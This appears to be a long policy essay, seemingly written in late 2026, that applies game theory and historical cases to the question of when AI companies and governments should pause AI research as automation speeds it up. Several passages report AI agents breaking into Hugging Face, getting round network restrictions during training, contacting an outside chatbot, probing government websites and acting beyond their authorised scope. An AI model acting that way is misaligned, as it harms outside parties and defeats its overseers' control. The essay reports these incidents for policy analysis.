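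Suppose A sends the first message and gets no reply. Either the message or B's reply got lost. The chance that it was the message is slightly more than half (50.25%), because B can reply only if the message arrives. Even if B would pause after receiving the message, pausing gives A an average of

0.4975 × 4 − 0.5025 × 6 ≈ −1.0

so A continues. Now suppose B received the first message and replied, but heard nothing more. There is again a 50.25% chance that the last message B sent got lost. In that case A has had no reply, and we know that it will continue. So B continues too. The same reasoning applies after ten messages or ten thousand. However many times the laboratories confirm that they both know, neither of them pauses.

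Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and real people would probably act after a dozen confirmations. The result also requires the loss from pausing alone to be larger than the gain from pausing together. If the gain were 6 and the loss 4, A would pause even without a reply, as long as it expected B to pause after receiving the message.

Whether laboratories act together also depends on how the news reaches them. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, so neither relies on the other for the news. In a simple version, the mediator sends each laboratory one message, with the same 1% chance of loss. A laboratory that receives it can be 99% sure that the other did too. If the other will pause on receiving it, pausing gives an average of 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 6 = 3.9, so one message from the mediator can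 lead both to pause, which thousands of private confirmations could not do.

*Faulty Communication* finds that public meetings can fail in the same way as private conversations when there are more than two players and they never all meet at once. A single announcement to all AI companies may therefore do more to help them act together than separate meetings, even if they hear the same thing.

### When companies read the evidence slightly differently

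Coordination can also fail because laboratories have slightly different evidence, even if every message arrives. Let θ be what each of two laboratories gains if both pause, and let L be the extra loss from pausing alone.

| | The other laboratory pauses | The other laboratory continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | θ | θ − L |
| Continue | 0 | 0 |

If θ is common knowledge, both laboratories continue when it is below 0, and both pause when it is above L, because pausing is then worthwhile even if the other continues. Between 0 and L, each wants to do whatever the other does, so they could both pause or both continue.

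In practice, each laboratory has only its own estimate of θ. Economists call this kind of model a global game. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through a version by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which L is 1 and each player's estimate contains a small, independent error. The argument for any L goes like this:

1. A laboratory whose estimate is below 0 continues, whatever it expects the other to do.
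2. If its estimate is exactly 0, there is a 50% chance that the other's is below 0. Pausing would therefore lose at least L/2 on average, so it continues. The same is true if its estimate is slightly above 0.
3. Each laboratory can work out that the other will continue at those estimates too, which makes pausing too risky at slightly higher ones. Repeating this step raises the limit towards L/2.
4. The same reasoning works downwards from L, above which a laboratory pauses whatever the other does.

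The two limits meet at L/2. A laboratory at that point thinks the other is equally likely to pause or continue, so it expects

½ × θ + ½ × (θ − L) = θ − L/2

which is 0 when θ is L/2. Each laboratory therefore pauses only if its estimate is above L/2, however small the errors are. When θ is between 0 and L/2, both laboratories would be better off with a joint pause, and both will usually continue. Morris and Shin show that the cutoff is the same with a very large number of players.

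This raises the action threshold. In the running example, b is 90 and c is 10, so a joint pause gains each laboratory an average of

θ = p × 90 − (1 − p) × 10 = 100p − 10

where p is the probability of a takeoff. The table shows how the threshold depends on L.

| Extra loss from pausing alone (L) | Both prefer a joint pause if p is above | Each pauses if its estimate of p is above | Each would pause even alone if p is above |
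|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 40 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 80 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If L is 40 and both laboratories put the chance of a takeoff at 25%, each would gain 15 from a joint pause, but neither pauses. Each is worried but unsure of the other, though an outsider might conclude that neither is worried.

Near the cutoff, one laboratory may also pause alone. Suppose the true probability is 30% and L is still 40. Each laboratory's estimate is equally likely to fall above or below 30%, so there is a 25% chance that both pause, a 25% chance that neither does and a 50% chance that only one does. A laboratory that pauses alone loses 20, which could discourage everyone from trying again.

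Companies could lower the threshold by reducing L. For instance, each could promise to pause only while independent inspectors confirm that the others have paused too. Public evidence can also help. Morris and Shin explain that a public announcement can move people more than its content seems to justify, because people also learn from it what everyone else has just heard. But a reassuring announcement could, for the same reason, stop a joint pause that private evidence would have supported. Even if θ became common knowledge, both laboratories might continue when it lies between 0 and L, since neither wants to pause first.

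The model assumes that a laboratory gains nothing by continuing while its rival pauses. If the resulting lead is worth more than θ, continuing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The laboratories are then in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would do better if both paused than if both continued. Common knowledge of the danger can't solve this, because each knows that the other has a reason to break any agreement. They would pause only if an agreement were enforced or the danger were so great that neither wanted the lead.

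### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Experiments modelled on climate negotiations suggest that a known danger point can provide that kind of motive. If countries know that emissions above a certain level will cause a catastrophe, each has a strong reason to do its share, as long as it expects the others to do theirs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in a game played by groups of people. When players knew where the threshold was, cooperation was almost certain. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

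An example with made-up numbers shows why. Ten AI companies can each give up units of computing power to prevent a catastrophe. A company loses 1 for each unit it gives up, and every company loses 20 if the catastrophe happens. If everyone knows that 50 units are enough and fewer are not, the companies can agree to give up 5 each. A company that broke the agreement would save 5 but lose 20, so it has no reason to break it.

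Now suppose that the number of units needed is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 70. Within this range, each extra unit reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 1/40. That is worth 20/40, or 0.5, to the company that gives up the unit, which is less than the 1 it loses by doing so. The reduction is worth 5 to all ten companies together, but each would rather leave it to the others. If every company gave up 7 units, each would lose 7 and avoid a loss of 20, yet each would still have a reason to give up fewer.

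The agreement holds only if the uncertainty is small enough. If the number of units needed is between 45 and 55, each extra unit a company gives up is worth 2 to that company, so it wouldn't gain by giving up less. The dividing line in this example is a range 20 units wide, so narrowing the range from 25 to 15 could save the agreement, but narrowing it from 40 to 25 would not help.

Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line and tested it in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. As they expected, players' behaviour was very sensitive to uncertainty near the line. Better measurements of AI research automation could therefore have little effect on cooperation for a long time, and then suddenly have a large effect.

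Uncertainty also makes promises less reliable. In threshold experiments, players who know the threshold usually propose, pledge and contribute similar amounts. Players who don't know it pledge less than they proposed and contribute less than they pledged. They still tend to cooperate more than players who face no threshold, so warning people about a danger point can do some good even if nobody can say where it is.

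One response is to agree on a limit anyway. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) point out that climate negotiators first did this in the Copenhagen Accord, which set a limit of 2 °C on global warming. AI companies could likewise agree not to let AI do research without human involvement. An agreed limit gives everyone something to check, but it doesn't change where the real danger begins, and a company that thinks the limit is too strict may still be tempted to break it.

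Another response is to look for signs that the threshold is near. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes some early experimental evidence that such warnings may improve cooperation. For AI, a warning would have to reduce the uncertainty a great deal, because informed people disagree about whether even full automation would cause an explosion, as well as about how much automation would start one.

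### Did 2026 provide an alarm?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave every AI company the same public example of a serious failure. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else.

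Other executives answered within days. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council.

According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. Axios reported that President Trump rejected AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

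He was more willing to talk to China. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The dialogue gives each government a way to find out what the other believes, but the announcement didn't commit either to a slower pace.

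Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that the heads of major AI research groups would still be dismissing fears of catastrophe when AGI was almost ready. By September 2026, the heads of three leading companies had publicly called for more caution or endorsed that call, which counts against his prediction unless AGI is still far away. He did allow that the signs might become so blatant near the end that people would feel able to say AGI was close. His broader prediction, that no event would produce general agreement on what to do, has held up better.

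Grace's account of gradual escalation fits these events well. A few people had been worried for years, a public failure made the worry easier to voice, and one executive's essay made it easier still for others. But the Hugging Face break-in may not have caused the essay, since Anthropic was also watching its own research speed up.

### What did everyone come to know?

The clearest change is that the head of a frontier AI company can now call for slower progress without becoming an outcast in the industry. This is close to common knowledge, because Amodei, Altman and Musk all made public statements and each knows that the others have seen them.

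There is less agreement that AI progress is accelerating. METR's November assessment gave everyone the same figure for Anthropic's speed-up, but the figure is uncertain and much of the evidence behind it is secret. A rival executive knows that everyone has heard the figure, but not how many believe it or expect the acceleration to continue.

People disagree even more about the danger. Trump and Zuckerberg did not accept that it justified a general slowdown, and those who did may have had different dangers in mind. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents could escape their developer's control and attack another company. That is a good reason to improve security, but it is little evidence that AI research is about to speed itself up. Someone who wants tighter control of AI agents and someone who fears a takeoff could both endorse Amodei's essay and then disagree about whether to pause.

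To pause together, the companies would also have to know what the others will do. Public endorsements are weak evidence of this, because a company that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to endorse a pause even if it plans to continue. If 95% of companies that would join a pause would endorse one, and so would 60% of those that wouldn't join, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. It would raise the estimated probability that a company will join from 20% to only 28%. Agreeing to let inspectors check training plans could be stronger evidence. If 80% of the companies that would join would agree to this, but only 20% of the others, the ratio would be 4 and the estimate would rise from 20% to 50%.

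The companies' behaviour in the following weeks was also hard to interpret. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI halted some of its work, but it did so in response to its own safety problems, so this is weak evidence of whether it would join a general pause. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September covered internal controls and auditors, not the speed of research.

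None of this shows that Amodei or Altman was insincere. In the global game, companies would first make the commitments that lose them little if nobody follows. Letting in evaluators has a small L, because a company that does it alone keeps its chips, its staff and most of its lead. Slowing research has a large L, and Amodei proposed that companies coordinate it. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would behave in much the same way, so the events of 2026 can't show which game they are playing.

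The evaluators could act as the mediator in the email game by telling every company at the same time whether each was keeping to an agreed pace. A company would be less afraid of pausing alone, because it would soon learn if a rival had carried on. If companies still refused to slow down, lack of trust would be a less convincing excuse.

Evaluators could report how much computing power a company had used for training, or whether it had stopped a particular kind of work, without revealing the research methods that Anthropic wants to keep from other developers.

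## How much evidence should move an AI developer?

Until outside evaluators can report on every company, each developer has to judge for itself how fast its research is accelerating. Developers see the evidence first. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express reports that these models caused the speed-up METR measured. The public learned of the speed-up in November. A developer can also react faster than anyone else, because it can stop its own training run without waiting for a law or a treaty.

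The developer also has the strongest commercial reason to decide that the signs are harmless. Investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November, though the figure later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A long halt would put much of that value at risk.

Suppose a company would report "not crossed" 95% of the time if it hadn't crossed a danger threshold, and half the time if it had. An observer who thought the chance of a crossing was 50% should lower it only to about 34% after hearing "not crossed", but raise it to about 91% after hearing "crossed". An admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial because it goes against the company's interest.

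That may not hold for a company that is selling shares, since investors may like AI that speeds up its own development. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. If this incentive led a company to announce a crossing in 25% of the cases where there wasn't one, the announcement would raise the observer's estimate only to 67%.

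### From closer review to a full stop

A developer has many options short of stopping. The next table gives illustrative figures on the earlier scale, where a takeoff does 100 units of harm if nobody responds. As before, p* is the cost divided by the harm prevented.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review AI-written research more closely | 0.2 | 5 | 4% |
| New models wait two weeks before doing research | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
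| The next training run starts six weeks late | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| The company stops training alone | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| All leading companies stop together | 15 | 75 | 20% |

Stopping alone requires four times as much confidence as stopping together, mainly because rivals could still cause most of the harm.

Suppose the company initially puts the chance of a takeoff at 15%, then finds that its pace of progress has doubled. If this would happen in 90% of cases where a takeoff is coming and 30% of cases where it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the estimate rises to about 35%. On these figures, the company should do everything in the table except stop alone.

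The table lists costs and harms to society as a whole. A company that counts harm to outsiders at half its proper weight will double every threshold. At 35% it would still review research more closely and make new models wait, but it wouldn't delay the training run or join a general stop. This is a good reason to set thresholds before anyone knows how much money depends on them.

### What the companies have written down

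Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published thresholds for AI research automation, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) still treated that version as the latest in November.

A company crosses Anthropic's threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

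Doubling the rate of AI progress would probably take much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined 9-fold gain. To double that rate, a company would have to make two years' progress, an 81-fold gain, in one year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' normal progress in algorithms.

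Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has one threshold for acceleration and another for full automation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the thresholds in the last column may have changed since.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | "Double the rate of progress", with further acceleration likely | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | A full generation of improvement in a fifth of the usual time |
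| Automation | Replaces all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Does the work of any team improving AI capabilities at about the same cost | An AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist |
| Baseline | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate without much help from AI, over at least three model generations | "Historical rates", without dates | Progress in 2024 |
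| How long it must last | No minimum | No minimum | Several months |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A "governance function" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| What follows | Outside review if the public risk report is heavily redacted, and delay in some circumstances | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or high-risk internal use | Safeguards during development as well as before release |

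The OpenAI entries are for its "Critical" level. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for AI that helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would.

None of the three requires a company to stop training as soon as it crosses the threshold. Google sets safety conditions for crossing either of its thresholds but explicitly says they don't apply to further development. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company hadn't yet specified them.

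Critics also object that companies assess themselves. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that Google's new governance section is thin and that the company has limited accountability to outsiders.

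Anthropic has changed its threshold several times as its models got closer to it. An earlier version, which ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces, covered AI that could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy has no entry-level test. The February rewrite also withdrew the company's promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

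In April, Anthropic clarified that the doubling referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a constant or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI research tools kept it steady, the threshold wouldn't apply, even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without the tools.

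This makes sense if the aim is to detect an intelligence explosion, because steady progress gives society more time. But people at such a company could still lose the ability to check the research AI does for them, and the acceleration threshold wouldn't detect that. A company could also keep revising its threshold like this to avoid ever meeting it. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done this, because it announced in November that it had met the stricter threshold.

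### How they would judge a doubled pace

When companies release a model, they publish a system card describing its capabilities and safety. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 came from adding more recent internal models.

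Anthropic's conclusion changed just as quickly. At the start of November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, argued that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded that this model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met it, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

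As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But anyone who relied on the Opus 5.5 card in September would have seen a figure well short of two, seven weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met. "At least 1.5" doesn't rule out two, but it isn't much help to someone who has to decide whether two has been reached.

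Estimates like this can miss an acceleration because they need several models and enough time between them. Suppose progress normally adds 15 points a year to a capability index, and each model's score has an error of about 2 points. Over six months, progress at twice the normal pace adds 15 points, and progress at 1.5 times the normal pace adds about 11. The error in the difference between two scores is nearly 3 points, so six months of data often wouldn't be enough to tell the two paces apart. After a year the gap is 7.5 points and much easier to detect, but by then the company may have made up to two years of progress at the normal pace.

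UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company hasn't always noticed significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. The policy partly allows for such delays by counting acceleration the company expects as well as what it observes. This made the November decision earlier, but also harder for outsiders to check, because they can't see the models the expectation depends on.

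OpenAI and Google would assess the same doubled pace differently. To reach OpenAI's Critical level for acceleration, a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, would have to take four weeks instead of about twenty. At twice the old pace it would take about ten, which is far from that level. At Google, someone would have to decide whether a doubling is "substantial" and which historical rate to compare it with. The choice of rate matters because twice the pace of 2024 is much faster than twice the pace of a slow year.

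People can disagree about whether an event crosses even a detailed threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. A change in the pace of research is much easier to explain away than a break-in, which is at least a definite event.

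### What set off the pauses of 2026?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in 2026. The table lists the main cases.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | Reason | End or restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Two weeks for the first; 28 August for the second |
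| 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Followed breaches of outside organisations during tests | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got round network restrictions during training | When OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | No date |
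| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models, and early training of the next one | To let safety and security work keep up; no incident | Training in January; no release date |

Every OpenAI pause followed an incident or a finding about what a model might do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) did mention "rapid progress in our internal research" in August, but as something that made the other two problems more urgent. Earlier that month, OpenAI had decided that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It didn't wait for proof, which is how a developer with a low action threshold would act.

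Reports differ on what triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India traces it to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI hadn't authorised the behaviour.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced an end to that pause, but Techkoll lists the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, Sol, on 17 November. OpenAI may have resumed training before then, or it may have released models that it had largely trained before the pause. Outsiders can't tell which from a restart condition that depends on OpenAI's own confidence.

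Anthropic's November delay is the closest case to a pause over acceleration. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei announced it in an essay that Anthropic presented as the second part of his September call for a slowdown. The delay came twenty days after the company told investors that it had met its acceleration threshold. According to Scripps News, Amodei described the delay as a proactive step, not a response to a security or safety risk. That doesn't prove that meeting the threshold caused the delay, because the company had already faced months of incidents, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes growing criticism from people in AI safety.

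The company will start early training six weeks later than planned, and is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computers that better protect its models from theft. METR estimates that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, so six weeks now brings about as much progress as eleven weeks did at the old rate. The delay is therefore more useful than it would have been in 2024, if safety work has sped up too.

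Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This may matter more in the long run because it adds two weeks to each research cycle, which slows research more as cycles get shorter. The wait reduces the number of cycles a year by about 13% if a cycle would otherwise take 90 days, by 32% if automation cuts that to 30 days, and by half if it takes only 14 days. If every cycle required a new model, the rule would also prevent the vertical asymptote that Ord discusses, since no cycle could take less than two weeks.

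But the rule has a gap, because a company can improve the software around a model, or give it more compute, without training a new one. Anthropic could also be tempted to shorten the wait just when it starts to slow the company down.

### If one company stops, do others take the lead?

Anthropic no longer promises to meet strict safety standards regardless of what its rivals do. Its reasoning is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Google likewise argues that some of its safeguards will do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

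Whether a careful company reduces the risk by staying ahead depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose its system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has an 8% chance. If only the first system built matters, because it shapes everything that follows, stopping would let the rival build first and raise the risk from 5% to 8%.

But each system may be dangerous in its own right. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

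1 − 0.95 × 0.92 = 12.6%

and stopping reduces it to 8%. For stopping to make things worse, the rival would have to become so much more reckless that its own risk rose above 12.6%. A system that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whoever built it, so people who worry mainly about misalignment should find the competitive argument weaker than people who worry mainly about who gains power.

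The argument is also weaker against short delays, because a company three months ahead can pause for six weeks and still be in front. Anthropic's policy requires a version of this if the company has a model that crosses its threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

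Anthropic may rarely have that evidence, because it can see little of its rivals' unreleased models. Another commitment requires it to match its competitors' safety measures, with delays if necessary, but only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither commitment applies when the evidence about competitors is unclear, which will probably be most of the time. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

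Staying ahead may also protect society less than it seems to, because a rival could steal the leader's model and gain the leader's progress. More capable models are also more valuable to steal. Google recommends its strongest security for a system that can automate AI research because thieves could use it to reach far greater capabilities quickly.

A delay also does not always do the commercial damage that companies fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its November delay. This was one announcement about a short delay, and an indefinite halt might have affected the shares very differently, but it suggests that companies can afford some caution.

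Rivals can also all use the same argument. In 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Google takes other companies' models into account when judging how much danger its own release would add. Suppose the riskiest model in public use has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new release is allowed to be 20% riskier than the last. After ten releases the risk could reach 6.2%, although every company could truthfully say that it had added only a little.

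If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. When the company relies on such a comparison because the industry's overall risk is high, it must also explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to use such comparisons casually, but they don't set a level of risk at which the company would have to stop whatever its rivals were doing.

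## How much evidence should move a government?

A government can order every AI company in its territory to stop, which no company can do to its rivals. This makes government restrictions much more effective than one company stopping alone. On the figures used earlier for developers, a company needed 80% confidence in a takeoff to justify stopping alone, but only 20% if its rivals stopped too.

In other ways governments are worse placed than developers. They have less information, because companies have no legal duty to disclose most of what IFP thinks would show how far they have automated their research. Governments also act more slowly. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, the pace of progress would nearly triple in that time. Governments also have to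 justify a restriction to legislators, courts and the people it affects, whereas a company can delay a model without explaining itself.

Governments move slowly, which is a reason to start preparing on weak evidence. By the time the evidence is strong, there may be no time left to act on it. But governments can also compel companies to obey, so there is reason to demand strong evidence before restricting anyone. A mistaken order affects careful and careless companies alike and may be hard to repeal. Officials can also abuse the power to issue such orders. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow research everywhere except at a favoured company.

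### The swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976, American officials made both decisions at the same time. That January, flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One soldier died, and tests found a swine flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate nearly the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million.

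Vaccination began in October. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared. In December the government suspended the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. Later research put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. That risk would have been worth taking in a severe pandemic, but none occurred.

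Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in early 1977, asked two Harvard professors what had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) concluded that officials had decided more in March than they needed to. Manufacturers had to start work in the spring to have a vaccine ready by the autumn, but officials could have waited several months to decide whether to inject it, while doctors watched for new cases.

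An example with made-up numbers shows the benefit of deciding separately whether to make a vaccine and whether to give it to people. Suppose making the vaccine costs 1 and giving it to everyone costs another 4, including side effects. If an epidemic comes, vaccinating in advance prevents 50 units of harm, while vaccinating only after a new outbreak prevents 35, because some people catch the disease first.

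| Plan | Average gain if the chance of an epidemic is 2% | If it is 10% | If it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the vaccine, and give it only if an outbreak comes | −0.4 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Make it and give it to everyone at once | −4 | 0 | 15 |

Making the vaccine is worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic is above about 3%, but giving it to everyone at once is the best plan only if the chance is above about 21%. A government that treats these as one decision will either make the vaccine too late or give it to everyone too early.

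Officials in 1976 objected that flu might spread faster than they could vaccinate people. If vaccinating after an outbreak prevented only 10 units of harm, the stockpile would never be the best plan in this example. So separating the decisions makes sense only if the government can act quickly once it decides to. For AI, that means having legal powers, inspectors and tested procedures in place beforehand.

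The comparison with AI has several weaknesses. A laboratory can identify a flu virus, and new cases would have shown whether it was spreading, but no test shows that a takeoff has begun. Officials could also study earlier pandemics, whereas there has never been an AI takeoff. A virus doesn't respond to policy, but a company that expects a restriction may hurry to finish a training run or stop publishing its measurements. And doctors had a vaccine they expected to work, while nobody has shown that any measure would make a takeoff safe.

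The most relevant part of the programme that Neustadt and Fineberg describe may be that it steadily eroded trust in public health authorities. A government that prepares openly, and says it is only preparing, has less to retract if nothing happens.

### Does asking for evidence cause delay?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that "highly committal" AI policies should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. Supporters of this evidence-based approach worry that rules based on speculation will address the wrong dangers. They want to know how much danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools, such as internet search.

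What counts as evidence varies by field. Health regulators usually want randomised trials or data on patients, whereas economic policymakers also accept theory and forecasts. The economists' standard suits a takeoff better, because nobody can run a randomised trial of one. Supporters of evidence-based policy accept that tobacco and oil companies used scientific uncertainty to prevent action. They therefore want governments to help produce evidence by encouraging tests before models are released, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, tracking harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. But many of these measures concern models that the public can use, and a takeoff would begin with models that companies use internally.

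Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can make evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and unprecedented dangers have no record to study. A government that responds only to harm it has observed would not act until a takeoff had already caused harm.

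When companies disclose selectively, their silence can also be evidence. Suppose a company would publish its rate of progress 80% of the time if the figures were reassuring, but 40% of the time if they pointed to a takeoff. Silence is then three times as likely if a takeoff is coming, and would raise a government's estimate of the chance of a takeoff from 15% to about 35%. A government that counts only published findings would leave its estimate at 15%.

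Demands for more evidence have also been used to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped the company play down the danger of smoking and later regretted it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that the 2024 article calling for evidence-based policy didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to industry. Those ties are a good reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

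The tobacco comparison fits an AI takeoff less well because many of the warnings come from inside the industry. IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. A company could still support regulation in general but ask for more evidence whenever somebody proposes a particular rule.

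Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing understanding.

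They list 15 goals that governments could pursue without first agreeing on which AI risks are real. These include registering frontier models, reporting how companies use their computing power, having outsiders assess risks and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of these goals and the United States met one, by having a government institute for AI safety.

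Requiring documents matters because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since the record could be used against them in court. Companies could avoid measuring acceleration for a similar reason. If a law penalised them for reporting fast progress but didn't require them to measure it, their safest course would be to stop measuring.

One objection to reporting rules is that they will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the reports persuaded policymakers to go further, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work. That is a good answer if the reports are accurate, but poorly chosen indicators could create a false alarm. For instance, a government that treated the share of code written by AI as a measure of danger might restrict companies whose models were improving no faster than before.

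The two sides largely agree on what to do now. Both want more disclosure, outside testing and protection for researchers, and neither thinks speculation alone justifies heavy restrictions. They mainly disagree about whether calls for evidence will lead to those measures or become a reason to postpone them.

### The case for resilience

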